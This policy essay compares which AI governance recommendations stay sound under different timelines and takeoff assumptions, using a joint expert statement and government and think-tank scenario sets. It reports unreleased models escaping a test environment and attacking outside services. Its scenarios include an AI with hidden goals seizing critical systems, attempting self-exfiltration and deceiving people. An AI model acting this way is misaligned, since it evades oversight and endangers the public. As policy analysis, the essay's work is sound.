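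In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work. They expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years. They also doubt that anyone can build AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median estimates between 2030 and 2035 for when AGI would arrive. Any advice the two groups share probably doesn't depend on timelines or takeoff speed, because they disagree so much about both.

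### The workshop behind the statement

The statement grew out of a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025 on using AI to automate AI research. It lasted a day and a half and brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended and tried to find near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they found none.

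*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Each group could explain away evidence against its view. If an AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one group takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blames the software tools and expects a quick fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance. If they are right, governments can't wait for the experts to agree, which makes measures that both groups accept more valuable.

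### What the two sides agree on

The six authors agree on these recommendations:

- Fund research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that work even if alignment remains unsolved.
- Don't give current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Require developers to be open about their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
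- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Watch for rapid AI progress happening in secret, which all six consider dangerous.

They also agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.

The statement doesn't call for racing China, a long pause or nationalising the AI companies. Leaving out a pause is the most informative omission, because Kokotajlo's group favours slowing down and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. The case for a pause evidently depends on assumptions about takeoff or misalignment that only one side accepts. Leaving out a race with China is much weaker evidence, since neither side wanted one to begin with. To find out how much of Aschenbrenner's advice is robust, someone who agrees with him would have to take part in a similar exercise.

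The list also omits laboratory security, although the case for basic protection against theft depends on very few assumptions. A measure's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it is fragile.

### A shared forecast that events overtook

The six authors also agreed on what the world would probably look like in early 2029. People would still do most jobs, and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". Kokotajlo's group agreed "only barely", and events contradicted the second prediction within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*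 (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and says one of its internal models found the core algorithm with no human input.

The policy agreement survives faster progress quite well. Its authors based most of it on the AI they already had, which they considered misaligned in ways that tests often miss. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. Faster progress makes audits and limits on AI control more urgent, and gives nobody a reason to oppose them.

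The recommendation to spread AI through the economy is less likely to survive a change in assumptions. The reasons given for it were its immediate benefits, what people would learn about AI's strengths and risks, and the help it gives defenders. If AIs become very capable sooner than expected and remain misaligned, wider use also gives them more opportunities to do damage.

The forecast probably affected what the authors left out more than what they included. People who expect several quiet years can agree on audits and research and postpone their argument about a pause. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their opposition to heavy restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's group had brought its forecasts forward and was calling for a pause or substantial slowdown. Both sides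 can still support everything on the shared list, but Kokotajlo's group no longer thinks it is enough.

### Which shared measures have become law

American states have adopted several of the transparency measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, summarises both laws. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

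These laws still let companies keep a good deal secret. IFP points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped and hacked other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the measures both camps support. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on incident reporting and safety frameworks.

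### When the two sides' measures conflict

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government is unlikely to succeed in dealing with the remaining disagreement by compromising. Transparency helps whichever side is right, so it needs no compromise. But restricting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence while concentrating power in a few companies, which they consider a serious danger if AI is a normal technology. Releasing models openly spreads that power and helps defenders, but could put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Doing half of each could leave a government exposed to both dangers.

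Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. They list three kinds of "no regret" measures:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the means to respond, through research, transparency and government expertise
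- preparing direct defences, such as early warning systems and AI tools that help software developers find weaknesses before attackers do

They also recommend open models and competition among regulators, but don't claim these recommendations are robust. They admit these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

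The case for resilience doesn't require believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that belief deeply wrong but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. This is some evidence that stronger defences would also appeal to people whose views are closer to Aschenbrenner's. But the essay also argues that the West should keep control of the technology, so the agreement doesn't extend much further.

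People looking for robust measures can also disagree about which ones qualify. In August 2026, IFP proposed 23 measures that it expects to cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. They include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected such controls, among other restrictions, in 2025. By May 2026 they called chip controls a modest intervention, but doubted that they would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by more than a few months. The controls will seem safer to someone worried mainly about losing a lead to China than to someone worried mainly about concentrated power.

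### Five futures from the British government

The five futures that GO-Science published in June 2026, for use across the British government, allow a more systematic test. For an earlier set, its team had described two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones and had experts choose five from a shortlist of 13. The new set uses the same method with six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

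| | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Security here includes both whether people can control AI and whether criminals can misuse it. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than today's.

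GO-Science doesn't name any policy as robust. It leaves British government policy out of the stories so that officials can add their own, and says its general findings aren't policy prescriptions. Officials are supposed to test a plan in each future, see where it fails, and look for actions that help in more than one future.

We can test the shared recommendations the same way. In Take-Off, AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems because officials fear losing a race, so a firm rule against giving it that control would prevent the disaster. In Slow Burn, the rule would do little harm, since most organisations already limit what AI may do. It would do more harm in Transformation Economy, where AI is mostly safe and a great deal of productivity comes from letting it work alone.

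Transparency helps less in Take-Off than its popularity as a recommendation suggests. A leaked memo reveals that the AI may have tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the concern because of the race and the AI's skilful deception. Better reporting would help only if someone had the authority and the will to act on it.

The choice of combinations limits what officials can learn. The only future with AI above expert level also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so officials can't separate the effects of the three. None of the five futures includes a takeoff in which AI stays under control, which is where Aschenbrenner's strategy would look best. They also leave out very capable AI with slow adoption, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. GO-Science acknowledges that this combination is possible, but generally assumes that better AI leads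 to wider use.

Users can narrow the range of scenarios further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. That is reasonable for studying how hospitals should use advanced AI, but a plan that works in all three could still waste money if AI progress slows.

### Ten endings from a European think tank

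The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) varied more of the assumptions that matter to the race with China. It reduced an initial 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable alignment method exists, whether America leads China by less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with outside experts.

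CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

The first scenario, Plateau, shows how a single event can reverse a recommendation. In 2027, a leading company attempts an enormous training run. In one ending, the result disappoints, investment collapses, and freely available models keep AI cheap and useful. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases the weights of a similar model with safeguards against misuse. Outsiders remove the safeguards that December, and hackers use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Banning the release of powerful models would prevent much of this harm, but in the first ending it could take away cheap tools for little benefit. Better defences against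 hacking are useful in both endings, because cybercrime also rises in the first.

From the whole set, CFG draws three main recommendations for governments: much more technical expertise, policy processes that can adapt quickly, and better foresight that includes specific numerical projections. It also recommends resilience, in cybersecurity and elsewhere. The call for expertise is more convincing because it matches the joint statement. The call for more foresight is less surprising from a team that produces scenarios. All of these recommendations are rather general, and an official who accepted them would still have to decide what to do about open models or China.

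CFG is more doubtful about an international agreement. It says meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents, because outsiders can't see what software a data centre is running. Plan A therefore needs stronger assumptions than anything on the shared list, including that both countries would let inspectors in before a disaster.

The nine questions leave out two assumptions that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely on heavily. CFG didn't vary whether superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage, because it thought it probably would. It also dropped an extremely sudden takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, because it thought this would mostly make misalignment more likely. A reader can't use the questions to find out whether racing still makes sense if nuclear weapons continue to deter the winner.

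The team discarded the combination of an arms race and no automated AI research as unrealistic. But governments can race because of a mistaken fear, as American worries about a "missile gap" showed, and racing would be most wasteful in that case. The team also left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because it thought safe release unlikely. As a result, these scenarios mostly test open release in cases where it goes badly.

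The set is also not independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on drafts, and CFG used their project's computing forecasts as an upper limit. Any resemblance between CFG's scenarios and theirs is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

### Robust and assumption-dependent recommendations

The joint statement, the two scenario sets and the earlier tests of single assumptions suggest the following division:

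| Recommendation | Robust? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and control | Yes | AI that sometimes misbehaves |
| Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Yes | Someone who can act on what they reveal |
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | AI that matters to public policy |
| Better defences against hacking and disease | Yes | Attacks from any source |
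| Basic laboratory security | Yes | Models or research worth stealing |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | For now | AI that nobody has shown to be trustworthy |
| Developing tools to verify an agreement | Mostly | Some chance that governments will want one |
| Chip export controls | Partly | A rival that needs the chips, and a good use for the extra lead |
| Open release of powerful models | No | Defenders gaining at least as much as attackers |
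| A government AGI project | No | Superintelligence soon, and a government people can trust with it |
| Racing | No | Manageable alignment, or a rival's victory being worse than losing control |
| A long pause or Plan A | No | Serious danger, and rivals that slow down too |

The measures that depend on strong assumptions aren't necessarily mistakes. Some of them may be the only adequate response if those assumptions are true.

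### Whether robust measures are too weak

A policy that has to be acceptable in every future can't include anything that does serious harm in one of them. This rules out a long pause, which would be harmful if alignment turns out to be easy. Such a policy may therefore help little in the future where people need it most. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that their list has this limitation and say that more work is needed to find options sufficient for the most extreme risks.

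One answer is to prepare strong measures now and use them only if certain warning signs appear. Suppose a pause would reduce expected loss by 0.20 in the worst future and add 0.10 in any other. Pausing immediately is better than doing nothing only if the worst future has more than a one-in-three chance. Now suppose a government can prepare for a pause at a cost of 0.005 and order one only after a warning. The warning comes in time in half of the worst futures, and there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in the others. If w is the chance of the worst future, the expected benefit of preparing is

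0.5 × 0.20w − 0.05 × 0.10(1 − w) − 0.005 = 0.105w − 0.01,

which is positive when w is above about 10%. Pausing immediately becomes the better choice only when w is above about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who considers disaster fairly unlikely could still want the option of a pause.

IFP proposes that experts specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from that research to safety work or to serving customers. People who expect AI progress to level off can readily accept such thresholds, because they don't expect anyone to reach them. IFP also proposes measures that would give the government the means to respond, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, and a data centre built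 so that outsiders can fully verify what happens inside it.

But IFP mainly wants governments and companies to have a plan, and doesn't ask them to commit to acting when they reach a threshold. In the October 2027 scene of *AI 2027*, a committee with a plan but no commitment would still have to vote on whether to act, with the same rival two months behind.

Preparation also depends on assumptions. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building government capacity before it is needed, assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that this capacity takes years to build. Many people on both sides could accept these modest assumptions. The assumption that a warning will come in time is harder to defend. If a timely warning came in only a tenth of the worst futures, preparing for a pause and waiting would never be the best choice in the example. The government would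 do better either to pause immediately or to do nothing, depending on how likely it thought the worst future was.

Toner and colleagues warn that the most extreme acceleration could happen inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting AI began operating outside it. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would make a timely warning more likely. But someone who expects takeoff to last only weeks can reasonably doubt that any government would read the reports, agree on what they mean and order a pause in time.
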